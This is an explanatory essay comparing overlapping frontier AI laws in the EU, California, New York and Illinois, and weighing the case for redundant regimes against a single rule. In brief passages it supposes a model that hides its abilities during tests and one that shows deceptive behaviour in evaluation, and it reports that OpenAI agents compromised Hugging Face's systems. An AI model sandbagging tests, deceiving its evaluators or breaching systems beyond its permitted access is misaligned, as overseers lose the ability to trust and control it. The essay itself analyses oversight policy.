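# Gaps, conflicts and duplicated demands among overlapping AI regulations

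## The regimes that one frontier developer answers to

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law and formal commitments that applies to companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Binding duties for these companies began in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and begin in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers wrote some of these laws separately and copied others from one another, so a large developer has to satisfy several at once, each with its own deadlines and officials. The overlap might cover dangers that any single law would leave out, but it might also use up effort without adding safety, or tempt each regulator to leave the work to the others.

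A *regime* is a set of rules or commitments and the body that enforces it or receives reports under it. To show how many regimes apply at once, this section uses the example of one developer in December 2026. It has its offices in California, sells access to its models across Europe and the United States, earns billions of dollars a year, and has trained at least one model large enough to fall under every law described below. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies in roughly this position.

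"Large enough" refers to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10^26 FLOP. The three state laws set their threshold at that figure, while the EU presumes that its strictest duties apply from 10^25, a tenth as much. The states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Compute appeals to legislators partly because a company can estimate it before training starts, when the model's capabilities are much harder to predict.

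### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a general law on AI products, and most of it concerns particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices. A separate part covers general-purpose models, with the strictest duties applying to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the whole European market. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft, and track and report serious incidents.

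The Act states these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can sign and follow it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, but as METR points out, it must still meet the Act's duties and demonstrate by some other adequate means that it does.

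A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It shares this with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Before putting a new model on the European market, it sends the AI Office a report that describes the model, justifies the judgement that its risks are acceptable and explains the safeguards. It should also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is similarly safe to or safer than an existing one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Nearly all of this documentation goes to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries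 only where publication helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Shortly before that year ended, the EU amended the Act, but the new dates do not cover frontier models. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and it lists no delay to the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's powers over those models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

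The amendment did change who supervises the developer. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system when the same provider built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore has one supervisor for both, which removes one overlap within the EU.

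Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes EU powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began. The AI Office has started by requesting documents. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their special duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, campaigners and researchers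 were still urging EU leaders, in an open letter, to ensure that the Commission moved on from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, focuses on disclosure. Its findings state an intent "to create more transparency" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the legislation archive AGORA), and it gives no official the power to block a model's release. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

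Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also receives reports of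 critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger or a violation.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, among other violations, so its published commitments are legally binding. It can still weaken a commitment if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

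The modest ceiling resulted from bargaining. State senator Scott Wiener proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened an expert group, whose report strongly emphasized transparency, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around its findings, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual independent audits from 2030, but this requirement was removed, as the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

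### New York

The New York legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law, and the two were quite different. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the original act would have prohibited deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original article, including the prohibition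 on deployment, and replaced it with a near copy of the Californian law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this the "Sacramento Effect".

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same purpose as California's law and most of the same wording. It lists the same ten framework topics, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle them, while California only requires them to describe their approach. New York leaves out protection for whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to have a disclosure statement that names their owners and contact people, and to renew it every two years. Without this statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Large developers also share the cost of running the scheme.

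Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a developer operates without a valid disclosure statement, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company of this size. The office's rulemaking power may matter more in the long run, because it can consider additional reporting or publication duties without going back to the legislature.

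### Illinois

Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. The Senate voted on the bill on 21 May 2026 and the General Assembly gave it final adoption on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* notes that the bill had broad support from both parties and the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic.

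The Illinois law shares the other two laws' aim of transparency and accountability, and its definitions, ten framework topics and penalties of $1 million and $3 million are similar to theirs. The developer files a disclosure statement here as well, but renews it every year. It sends incident reports to both the Attorney General, who also enforces the law, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The whistleblower protections are similar to California's.

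The audit requirement is new. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the duties on frameworks and transparency reports. It must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. METR reads the audit as a check on whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, and the auditor need not assess whether the models are safe.

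The framework and audit duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin in 2028, which several summaries give as the start of the main Illinois duties. The rest of the Act, including incident reporting, disclosure statements and transparency reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a year, Illinois will therefore require transparency reports that summarise assessments made under a framework, without yet requiring the framework. This should make little practical difference, because the developer already has a framework for California.

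### One template, three administrations

Lawyers who have read the same Illinois statute describe the result in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* concludes that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard". For Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the statute adds to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions fit, because they are about different things. The definitions and the core documents match closely enough for a company to write most of its material once. The offices, due dates, fees and extra duties do not match. (The copying has also confused some careful readers: Levi and colleagues give New York a 100-person harm threshold, but the amended act says fifty.)

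The match may not last, either, because nothing in the three statutes requires the state bodies to coordinate their changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York's office can write rules itself. The Illinois agency will make recommendations in an annual report starting in 2029.

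| Regime | In effect | Main duties | Receives reports | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for systemic-risk models), with the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Evaluation, risk mitigation, security, incident reporting; the Code adds a framework and model reports | AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of market access |
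| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Public framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries on internal use, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Cal OES | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As California, with a more detailed framework, a disclosure statement and fees, but no whistleblower rules | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
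| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As California, with a disclosure statement, fees and an annual independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Attorney General; the agency for disclosure statements | As New York |
| UK arrangements | Voluntary | Model testing by agreement | AI Security Institute | None | None |
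| The company's own commitments | Date of publication | Whatever the company has promised | The public | None, except where a state law enforces the framework | As the state law provides |

If the developer hid one incident from all three states, and each state counted this as a single first violation, the penalties could reach $3 million in total. The European ceiling for a company with €20 billion in turnover is about two hundred times that amount.

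The last two rows of the table are regimes without a statute of their own. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary arrangements between developers and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Companies have also made public commitments, and 12 published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United States has no federal statute covering the field, although the White House has put pressure on state AI laws by executive order. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

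### Gaps, duplication and conflict

A *gap* is an event, model or developer that no regime covers. For example, none of the four laws requires a report if thieves copy the weights of a model offered only in the United States and nobody gets hurt. The state laws count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the EU's rules do not cover models that are not on the European market.

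*Duplication* arises when two regimes require substantially the same work and doing it for one does not satisfy the other. For each new model, our developer prepares a report for the AI Office and a transparency report for the American public. Both cover its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, but a confidential filing in Brussels does not satisfy California's publication requirement. The duties under the three state laws are also expressly "cumulative" with duties under other law, so compliance with one law is no defence under another.

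A developer can meet all three states' transparency-report requirements with one model card, so this overlap need not duplicate work. All three accept a report that forms part of a larger document, such as the model card that developers already publish with a release. The card's risk summaries must be machine-readable, which only Illinois requires.

A *conflict* exists when a developer cannot meet two demands at once, or when meeting one makes the other harder to meet. For example, a developer could not obey both an EU duty to keep a passage secret and a state duty to publish it. The state laws allow redactions to comply with federal or state law and do not mention foreign law, though their exceptions for trade secrets and public safety would probably cover most such cases. The milder kind of conflict is easier to imagine. New York and Illinois will require an incident report within 72 hours,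 when the engineers who know what happened may still be trying to contain the incident and find its cause, which the AI Office will want explained in a separate report.

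## The case that more regimes add coverage

In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau disputed the long-held view among specialists in public administration that it is wasteful for two agencies to do the same job. He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. The rudder had failed in some way, and the pilot had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and he thought this explained its reliability.

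Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* credits Landau with starting the modern defence of overlapping government programmes. Landau was thinking of the separate defence departments, the several intelligence services and the many programmes against poverty. Later scholars developed the poverty example, arguing that a family the food-stamp programme misses may still get a tax credit because a different department runs it.

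The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a highly reliable machine out of unreliable parts. Landau concluded that reliability grows much faster than the number of spare parts, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reprints. In a 1973 article on federalism, which Doran quotes, he wrote that if one system fails once in 100 times, two such systems fail together once in 10,000 times, and three once in a million, as long as they are "statistically independent".

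### The arithmetic of detection

The same reasoning applies to spotting danger. Suppose that each regime has a probability p of detecting some dangerous problem, such as a model that hides its abilities during its developer's tests. One regime misses the problem with probability 1 − p. If there are n regimes and their misses are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them detects it is therefore

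1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each regime independently catches 70% of problems, three regimes together would catch 97.3% (1 − 0.3^3). Out of 100 problems, one regime would miss an average of 30, two would miss 9, and three would miss fewer than 3. Even a weak regime helps, since adding one that catches 20% of problems to one that catches 70% would bring the total to 76%.

This argument assumes independence, meaning that a miss by one regime does not change the chance that the next will miss too. The regimes for frontier AI do not meet that condition, because Cal OES and its counterparts in New York and Illinois will learn of incidents mainly from the developer. An incident that the developer's staff never notice, or decide to hide, will probably reach none of them. The 97% figure is therefore an illustration of the argument, not an estimate of how well the three state laws would work. The formula also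 assumes that each regulator tries as hard as it would alone.

Doran notes that Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's, argued that overlapping systems can improve reliability without being completely independent. Suppose a second regime relies on much the same reports as the first and catches only a third of the problems the first misses. Detection still rises from 70% to 80%, though it would have reached 91% if the two were independent. Two regimes can also detect more than independent ones would if officials design the second to check what the first does not, since it may then catch nearly everything the first misses.

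Each added regulator raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way. If each of three regulators has a 10% chance of opening a needless investigation into a harmless event, the developer has a 27% chance of facing at least one. Extra checking is therefore easiest to justify where a miss would be catastrophic and a false alarm merely annoying. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, attacked lean organisations, in which "the failure of a single part can endanger the entire system", but they recommended adding spare parts at the points where a fault could make the whole programme fail. Frontier AI laws fit that advice fairly well, because they cover only the largest models and aim mostly at very large harms.

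### Three state laws as one set

For AI, the argument starts with what each state added. California required developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports and created an oversight office with rulemaking power. Illinois added an annual audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the three laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". In his view, they form a coherent regime that brings the United States surprisingly close to the EU's approach.

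The three states' laws can support one another, because the same companies offer the same models in all three states and can write a single framework for all of them. From 2028, California's Attorney General, who has no auditor, could learn from the published summary of an Illinois audit about a breach that California officials would otherwise have missed.

Dunne is persuasive about the result, but the history gives less support to "intentionally". New York's law matches California's only because of late amendments, and the Illinois law was somewhat unexpected. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) reports that AI safety campaigners had seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles to focus on implementing California's law.

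Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Californian, New York and Illinois bills, have jointly called on AI companies to agree to pace development until safety research catches up. Their call followed reports that OpenAI agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they stressed that such a pact would not replace state, federal or international action. Three laws can widen coverage whether or not anyone planned them as a set. But if they were planned as a set, someone would be looking for what all three leave out, and none of the statutes assigns that job.

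In public, the sponsors have argued less for having many regimes than for acting while Congress does not. On the day California's law was signed, Bores and his Senate co-sponsor Andrew Gounardes said that New York and California could create "a new, de facto national standard" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In a 2026 talk, Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, and said that SB 53 would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). These politicians would apparently welcome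 a federal law modelled on their own, with the overlapping state laws as a fallback until one passes.

### Surviving a defeat in one state

Federal pressure has already tested the insurance that state laws provide. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Colorado passed its own AI law in 2024. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

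Dunne also lists Utah and Texas among the states where federal pressure rolled back or narrowed legislation, while the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois went ahead. If California repealed SB 53 next year, New York would still require a large developer to provide a framework, transparency reports and incident reports.

EPIC has also defended the states' right to legislate. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", and the group told the Federal Trade Commission that the agency also lacks the power to preempt them. If EPIC is right, opponents of these laws must either persuade Congress to override them or defeat them state by state in court.

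The three state laws are not independent here either. A single act of Congress could displace them all, and a court that struck down a clause in California's law would give challengers an argument against the same clause in New York's. MultiState (2025) suggested that alignment might instead strengthen the laws against preemption challenges. That is plausible politically, since complaints about a patchwork carry less weight when the laws match. Among the binding regimes, only the EU's is beyond the reach of both Congress and American courts.

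### States as experiments

Landau's second argument for overlap is that any plan "constitutes an experiment" once it is in effect, as he wrote in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). On this view, governments should run several competing strategies at once and keep them separate so they can tell which works best.

In the summer of 2025, American states were considering a variety of AI bills. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared three of them and concluded from their differences that the debate about what should come next was not settled. Much of that variety disappeared when New York adopted California's text.

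The Illinois audit is now the clearest case of one state trying what others had rejected. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could return in California under the state's next governor, and by then California may have Illinois's results to study. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A few years of audits should show how serious that problem is. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate a model's risks and judge when it is ready for release.

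Other legislatures are copying the three state laws, though no one yet knows how well those laws work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Dunne describes a draft bill in Congress that builds on the states' template.

The experiment is also flawed because the same few developers answer to all three states and to the EU. Landau wanted the competing strategies kept apart so that each could serve as a control for the others. If serious incidents become rarer after 2028, nobody will be able to tell whether the Illinois auditors, the New York office or the European Commission caused the decline. Officials can still answer narrower questions, such as whether auditors find violations that the company had not disclosed.

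### If the laws are nearly identical

Supporters argue that because the three laws have nearly the same definitions and duties, each extra law adds little compliance cost. This is their reply to the objection that such similar laws cannot add much. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers that the core duties are "sufficiently aligned to support a single integrated program". It recommends designing incident response to meet the shortest deadline, which is 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

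OpenAI has already written a governance framework to align with all three states' requirements, which it released on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told Illinois senators in April that the three states could lead "in advancing aligned frameworks", an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty reports, so a developer could not easily avoid them.

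Shared definitions make another state's law cheaper to comply with, but they also make it likely to miss the same things. A fourth state with the same definitions would, for example, also leave out a theft of model weights that injures nobody. To add coverage while keeping costs low, states need to require the same paperwork but differ in who checks it and how. Audits, whistleblowers, reports from the public (which Illinois must accept) and the EU's power to evaluate models all add coverage, because each can reveal something the developer has not reported. A second office that receives the same incident report helps only if the first one overlooks it or fails to act.

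There is little evidence yet on whether these laws work. The New York and Illinois laws are not in force, and in February Wiener thought it too soon to judge even California's. The case for more regimes would be stronger if one caught a serious problem that another had missed, or if an audit led a developer to fix something that every other regulator had accepted.

Officials could also compare their files. Suppose California had received reports of 20 incidents and the AI Office reports of 15, with 10 incidents on both lists. California would have caught two-thirds of the incidents known to the AI Office. If the two regimes detected incidents independently, California would also have caught about two-thirds of all incidents, which puts the total at about 30. Together the two offices would know of 25, five more than California alone, and both would have missed about five. If instead all of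 the AI Office's 15 incidents were already in California's files, the second regime would have added no detections.

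## The case for a single set of rules

Supporters of a single set of rules expect a second regime to detect little that the first has missed, and they object to its cost. When Governor Hochul signed New York's law, she said it created "a unified benchmark" with California's (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar replied in January 2026 that two almost identical laws are worse than one (*New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*).

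California's and New York's laws use the same compute threshold and the same $500 million revenue line, so they apply to the same companies, but meeting California's requirements does not automatically satisfy New York's. Omaar also points to New York's ownership statement, its fees and its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, where California usually allows 15 days. Omaar calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research to administration.

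Omaar also argues that the overlap makes AI less safe, because either California's law is inadequate or New York's shorter deadline is unnecessary, and each state has fixed a provisional judgement in law. But nobody knew in 2025 which deadline would work better, and trying both is one way to find out. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's law on similar grounds, as a source of evidence for later federal policy. They also expect California's early choices to shape how the state manages risks for years, which is partly Omaar's point. A federal statute would also fix a provisional judgement, and would do so for all fifty states. A later article from the think tank, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), argues that the legal definition of a frontier model should change as the technology does.

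The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has objected to both the number and the content of the laws. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) warned of "a medley of compliance burdens" while New York's bill was still in its harsher original form. The March 2026 rewrite changed or removed every burden the paper listed except the 72-hour deadline.

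In a letter to a New York Senate committee, CCIA (2026) complained that the RAISE Act made developers liable for what other people did with their models. CCIA argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is to blame, not the engine's maker. That objection would apply equally to a single national law with the same clause, and the March amendments repealed the article CCIA objected to.

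The letter also warned against prescriptive rules. A law requiring two-factor authentication might have blocked passkeys, a newer and more secure way to log in. The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem because companies choose their own methods and must then keep to them, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reviews all three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. One can therefore share CCIA's worry about outdated rules and still favour a legal duty to disclose.

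Critics usually call overlapping AI laws a "patchwork". The word covers at least four complaints, any of which could be true without the others: duplicated filings waste effort, small differences between laws multiply legal risk, one state ends up setting policy for the whole country, and fixed costs favour the largest companies.

### Duplicated filings

Omaar's compliance tax harms safety only if the second filing takes substantial work after the first, and if the company would otherwise have spent that money or staff time on safety. Omaar does not estimate either. A developer can reuse its framework and model card in all three states, so most of the added work comes from what New York alone requires. Lawyers and accountants can handle the ownership statements and fees, but incident reports are more worrying because they take up engineers' time.

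Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that frontier developers were "not yet facing the substantial additional compliance burden" that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. Illinois has since added an annual audit, which will cost more than filing another copy of a report. But the audit doesn't duplicate existing work, so critics who think it worthless should object to audits themselves rather than to duplication.

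The states could also reduce the repetition themselves. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would save a developer work only if other states accepted the shared report in place of a separate filing. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that California and New York can already accept an equivalent federal standard, but that does not help a company that has to file in both states when there is no federal standard to meet instead.

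### Small differences and legal risk

In December 2026, CCIA (2026) still warned that varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards create legal uncertainty. The amount of uncertainty depends on how the rules differ. When one rule is a stricter version of another, a company can meet both by following the stricter one. A company that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and it could keep the same 72-hour target if ten more states set deadlines between three and thirty days.

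Conflicting rules are much worse for a company, because it has to check each law against all the others. With n laws there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check, which is 3 pairs for three states and 45 for ten. CCIA's claim is strong if future laws conflict in this way, but at present nearly all the differences between the three frontier laws are stricter or additional requirements.

Identical wording can still cause trouble if officials interpret it differently. California and New York both require a report when a model's deceptive behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. If a developer finds a model hiding its actions in a test and decides that this did not materially increase the risk, its decision has to satisfy both states' attorneys general. A New York court need not follow a Californian court's reading of the same sentence.

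New York's decision to adopt California's text is the best reply to this complaint. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the change may ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Some of the remaining differences are deliberate, and removing them would mean giving up provisions that some legislators wanted. According to City & State (2025), Governor Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite, and legislative leaders won back some stronger provisions before she signed the bill.

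### One state setting policy for the country

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told a congressional hearing that California and New York should not dictate AI policy for the nation. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, make a constitutional argument for the same position in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. Courts have long held that states may not place excessive burdens on interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. They argue that bills like those in California and New York risk breaking this rule because the costs fall well beyond the state's borders and far outweigh the local benefits.

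One state can set national policy only if companies find it easier to follow its rules everywhere than to run a separate version for each state. That seems likely for frontier models. Dunne expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies applied the EU's data protection law worldwide.

But this complaint is in tension with the previous one. If every developer follows one state's rules everywhere, there is in practice one set of rules, and the objection is to who wrote it. That objection is fair, since voters in Ohio did not choose California's legislators, but its weight depends on what the law makes companies do. New York's original ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm could have kept a product from customers in Ohio if the developer had withdrawn it nationwide. A duty to publish a safety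 framework takes nothing away from those customers, who can also read the framework.

Perault and Ramaswamy compare costs only with local benefits, so they also leave out benefits to people outside the state. If a transparency report exposes a weakness that would have led to a cyberattack, most of the people protected probably live outside the state that required the report. This strengthens the case for a national law, since national lawmakers could weigh everyone's costs and benefits, but it does not show that the state laws do more harm than good.

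### Fixed costs and small companies

If complying with one state's law cost every company $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company with revenue of $500 million but only 0.025% from one with $20 billion. The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that technology giants can absorb fragmented rules while startups face "an insurmountable barrier to entry". The App Association, which represents small software companies, told S&P Global that small businesses lack the resources to deal with 50 different regimes.

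The frontier laws exempt almost all of these companies. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run that reaches the laws' compute threshold costs about $140 million. A startup that can afford this is still exempt from most of the duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

The objection applied more strongly to New York's earlier bill. It defined a large developer by compute, as Morrison Foerster point out, so a company that spent heavily on training but earned very little could still have faced the full set of duties. The rewrite replaced the compute test with a revenue test.

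Small companies face a confusing set of AI laws, but most of those laws aren't about frontier models. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and increasingly aimed them at particular products and uses, such as chatbots. Engine, which represents startups, says the central problem is inconsistency rather than any single rule. That may well be right for a startup selling a chatbot in a dozen states, but merging the three frontier laws would barely help that startup. The US Chamber of Commerce's cost estimate also does little to support merging them. Crenshaw, who describes the estimate, starts from Colorado's general AI law, which the state has since replaced.

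In 2025 CCIA made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that the California and New York bills focused too much on large developers because small ones can also build influential and risky models. Lowering the revenue threshold would address that concern but make the startups' objection much stronger.

The fixed-cost argument has some merit for the companies that the laws do cover. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue has the same paperwork as one forty times its size, although New York divides its fees according to size. If the argument is right, established companies should also welcome regulation, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act. But they may have supported the act because it was easy to accept. CSIS observes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that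 matched what companies already did.

### One strong rule, one weak rule or none

Critics of the regulatory patchwork want different things in its place. R Street Institute's *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance* (2025) quotes President Trump's call for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", which doesn't specify how strict that standard should be. Asking whether critics would accept California's law if it applied nationwide can show whether they object to the number of laws or to what the laws require.

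Opponents sometimes complained about the number of laws before there was more than one. Hedger (2025) wrote *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* on behalf of NetChoice, another trade group, in June 2025, asking Hochul to veto New York's bill. His first objection was "a harmful patchwork of state-level regulations", though no state had yet enacted a frontier AI law. His second, that the bill wrongly placed liability on developers, would apply even if it were the only such law in the country.

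Charlie Bullock wants one strong rule. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he calls the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judges it "net-negative as written" because it would displace too many state AI laws. A single rule can be strict. The draft allows penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while the states set their limits per violation.

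Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants a single, less demanding rule. He argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". After the November elections, he argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) that the need to survive a presidential veto gives Congress an opening for light-touch regulation. CCIA is closer to this position, since it asks for a consistent national approach based on "targeted, practical safeguards".

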